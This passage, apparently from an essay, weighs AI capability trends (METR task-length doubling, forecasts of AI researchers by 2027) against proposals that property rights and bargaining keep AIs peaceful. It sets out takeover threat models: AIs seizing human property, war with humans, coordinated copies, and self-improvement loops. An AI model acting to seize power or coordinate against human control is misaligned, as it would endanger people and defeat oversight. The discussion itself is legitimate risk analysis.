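METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. That is a tenfold increase each year, whereas the settler population of the United States took ninety years to grow about thirteenfold.

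On AXRP, Assadi asked whether it would become hard to train an AI to give up its wages once it could do ten-hour tasks. Filan guessed that six-month tasks were a likelier point but didn't commit to that. Nine months later, METR estimated that the best public AI models could do tasks of up to 27 hours, using a new, harder set of tasks. At the rate METR reports, they would reach six months of full-time work in about another year and a half. These figures suggest how little time there might be to adjust, although task length doesn't measure power, and an AI that writes good software can't necessarily win a war.

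Bargains are harder to keep when power shifts quickly. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this commitment problem to AI. Humans would be the side growing weaker, so they might have reason to attack early, as the Powhatans may have done in Virginia. A slower shift would leave more room for a peaceful bargain, although humans might still lose a little more each year.

Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason. He also thinks humans and AIs might fail to agree on limits to a war, because AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing theirs. His analysis covers only AIs about as powerful as humans. He says strategic models don't apply to much stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

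Assadi expects the change to be gradual. Today's AIs are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so he thinks people and AIs will work together for a long time and AIs will come to depend on human property law. The main threat to this forecast is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. He uses Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model, in which the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it doubles less than once, progress slows down.

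Assadi thinks the recent figure is about as likely to be above one as below it. But past progress also relied on more chips and data, and a rapid feedback loop would not leave time to obtain them. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If these forecasts are right, AIs would have a year or two to become dependent on human property law, rather than the decades Assadi imagines.

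### One AI or many

Assadi accepts that property rights would do little against a single AI that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy. It wouldn't need anyone's trust, and no other AI would be left to learn from its example. A closely coordinated group of AIs would be just as dangerous. He thinks one slow-growing AI or twenty fast-growing ones would also be worse than many slow-growing ones, but he isn't sure which of the first two is riskier. He puts the risk of extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if humans follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

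Thompson's argument also depends on there being rival AIs wherever it relies on people being able to leave. Many AIs could be running without being rivals, because a million copies of one AI may all have the same goals. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely.

Having more rival AIs also raises the chance that at least one tries to seize human property. Suppose each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of trying, as in Filan's example. The chance that at least one tries is about 10 percent with 20 AIs and 63 percent with 200. Having many AIs makes people safer only if the others stop the first one that tries, and they may choose not to even if they can. The United States had enough soldiers to protect the Cherokees from Georgia, but its president preferred to let Georgia have the land.
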